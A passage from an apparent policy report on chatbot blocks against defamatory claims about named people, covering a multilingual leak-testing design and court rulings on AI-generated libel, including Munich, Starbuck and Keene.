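This gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations, and running 30 trials of each produces 3,600 answers. The languages cover four writing systems and include two in which refusals of harmful requests proved unusually weak.

Thirty trials are fewer than they seem. If a cell shows no leaks, the highest true leak rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

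1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A cell with a true leak rate of 5% would show no leaks about a fifth of the time. To push the limit below 1%, testers would need 299 trials per cell, or 35,880 answers in total. Pooling the results first would take less testing. Each language has 600 answers and each form of reference has 720, so if none of the 720 questions that use Hood's office produced a leak, the limit for that form would be about 0.4%. Pooling can hide a high leak rate in one combination, such as courtroom scenes in Korean, so testers should run any extra trials on the cells that leaked or came close.

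Testers should run two more sets of questions through the same 120 cells to measure over-blocking, one about namesakes and one about permitted facts about Hood, such as his time as mayor. This brings the total to 10,800 answers. Testers also need a baseline without the block, because a clean result in Yoruba might mean only that the model lacks information about Hood in that language. The company can get a baseline by switching its block off, and outsiders could try the API.

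Testers should score false claims, true information, refusals, deflections and admissions of ignorance separately. If an answer mentions a claim only to deny it, that should not count as a leak. When the complaint is about libel, new falsehoods about the person should also count as failures. Testers should run all the tests in the app, the API and the voice feature, because earlier blocks have differed between channels, and repeat them after each new model is released.

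### How far the law asks a block to reach

Only one of the main legal authorities deals directly with rewording, and it predates chatbots. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook (2019), a case about insults against an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a platform to remove exact copies of an unlawful post and also "equivalent content", which has different wording but essentially the same message.

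The court limited this duty to orders that specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the circumstances of the violation. The differences in wording must also be small enough that the platform need not judge for itself whether the new post is unlawful. By analogy, an order about Hood would cover "Hood served time for bribery" as a variant of "Hood went to prison for bribery". It might not cover "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" unless it also listed his office. The case concerned a company that hosts other people's posts, so it doesn't settle what a company must do about text from its own model.

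On that point, the Munich judgment treats an AI Overview as Google's own statement, because the software weighs and combines sources and produces claims that appear in none of them. The court therefore held Google directly liable and denied it the protections that search engines and hosting companies have. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but this theory of liability unusual.

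The LG München I ruling partly addresses rewording. Google argued that the claim was too vague because it did not specify the search terms, but the court held that the claim did not need to give the exact query. Google also argued that the text had since changed. The court found that this did not remove the risk of repetition, because the algorithms might produce the old statements again and Google had not signed a binding promise to stop. Each breach can cost up to €250,000.

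The injunction lists the forbidden accusations in general terms but ties them to the two overviews submitted as evidence. German courts usually extend such orders to statements with the same core meaning, though this judgment does not specify how far this applies to a model that words every answer differently. It does set one limit, which is that the publisher could not forbid a conclusion that readers might draw from the text themselves.

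The judgment also discusses what a company must do after a complaint. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and a similar text appeared eight days later. The court left open whether a duty to check an overview begins only with such a notice. But it said the duty should not be limited to obvious violations, because Google can compare its own summary with the sources.

Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin court saw AI summaries as digests of other people's websites and declined to attribute them to the search engine. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this approach and warns that broad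 liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Neither court decided what a private person could claim under data protection law. The Munich court held that the GDPR did not apply because the claimants were companies.

American law puts more weight on what the company knew. In a 2023 article, *Large Libel Models?*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a duty of "notice and blocking". Once someone tells an AI company about a specific false and damaging claim, the company should take reasonable steps to stop its model from repeating it. Volokh asks for a block because a model, unlike a website, has no libellous post to delete. The duty covers the accusation itself, so a filter that caught only one exact sentence would arguably fall short. Volokh does not specify how many reworded versions may get through, and no court has adopted his proposal.

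The two American rulings of 2026 fit the idea that notice matters, but neither deals with rewording. On 24 July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. All 22 statements came after Starbuck had written to Google's legal department twice. Adams did not know what those letters contained, but found it possible that they had identified the same accusations and that Google had done nothing.

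This leaves open whether notice of one falsehood counts as notice of the next. Adams came closest to answering that when she considered Starbuck's posts from 2023 and 2024, which concerned other false statements by an earlier Google chatbot, and declined to disregard them completely. Her decision is weak evidence, because Delaware requires a plaintiff at this stage to show only that success is possible. It still suggests that a company takes a legal risk if it blocks one accusation and ignores the pattern.

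A federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene v. Google proceed in September 2026. The dispute so far has been largely about disclaimers. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the attached warnings. Bot Mutiny, a small news site and the main source for the ruling, says the judge treated whether a disclaimer was present as a disputed fact.

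Keene's amended complaint gives a court a better chance to consider rewording. He says he told Google in May 2025 that the story of his life sentence was false, and that Google apologised privately. He alleges that an overview repeated the life sentence in June 2026, and that later ones called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Notice and blocking would plainly cover the June statement, which is a near repetition, but the later overviews contain different accusations, so the result may depend on how broadly the court reads his original notice. His claims are unproven, and Google had not answered them as of mid-October.

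A disclaimer can defeat a case. Adams recounts that OpenAI won Mark Walters's Georgia lawsuit in 2025, after the evidence showed that the user had seen warnings. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. A complainant who has sent a detailed notice is in a stronger position, so companies have a reason to act quickly even if their block is imperfect.

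### Whether blocking is a reasonable first remedy

The main argument for a block is speed. Google took more than three weeks to reply to the Munich publisher's online form, and its reply asked for more information. A false accusation of fraud or murder can do a lot of harm in that time. A company can add a name to a filter within minutes, without first deciding which version of the facts is true, and can easily remove it later. Blocking a private person like Holmen deprives the public of almost nothing, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot about him.

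Even an incomplete block helps if most people ask by name. Suppose 1,000 people ask about someone by name and 20 use a description. A filter that catches every question with the name and none of the descriptions still stops 98% of the questions. People who make the effort to get past it are also more likely to know that the answer is unreliable.

The case against blocking is strongest for people with a public record, like Hood, because it removes accurate information about them along with the false claims. It also affects other people with the same name. If a company blocks anyone who threatens to sue, politicians and businesspeople can easily suppress accurate criticism, since adding a name may be cheaper than investigating the complaint. Once the complaints stop, the company has little reason to repair the model.

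These objections apply mostly to blocks that cover everything about a person and never end. Blocking a name is defensible for the days or weeks a company needs to check a serious complaint, especially if the company tells users that the chatbot has made errors about this person and doesn't hint that the person did anything wrong. After that, sourced answers with a check for unsupported accusations serve a public figure better, though a private person may reasonably prefer to keep the block. In both cases, the company should test again whenever it changes the model and lift any block that no longer has a purpose, which OpenAI apparently failed to do for Hood.
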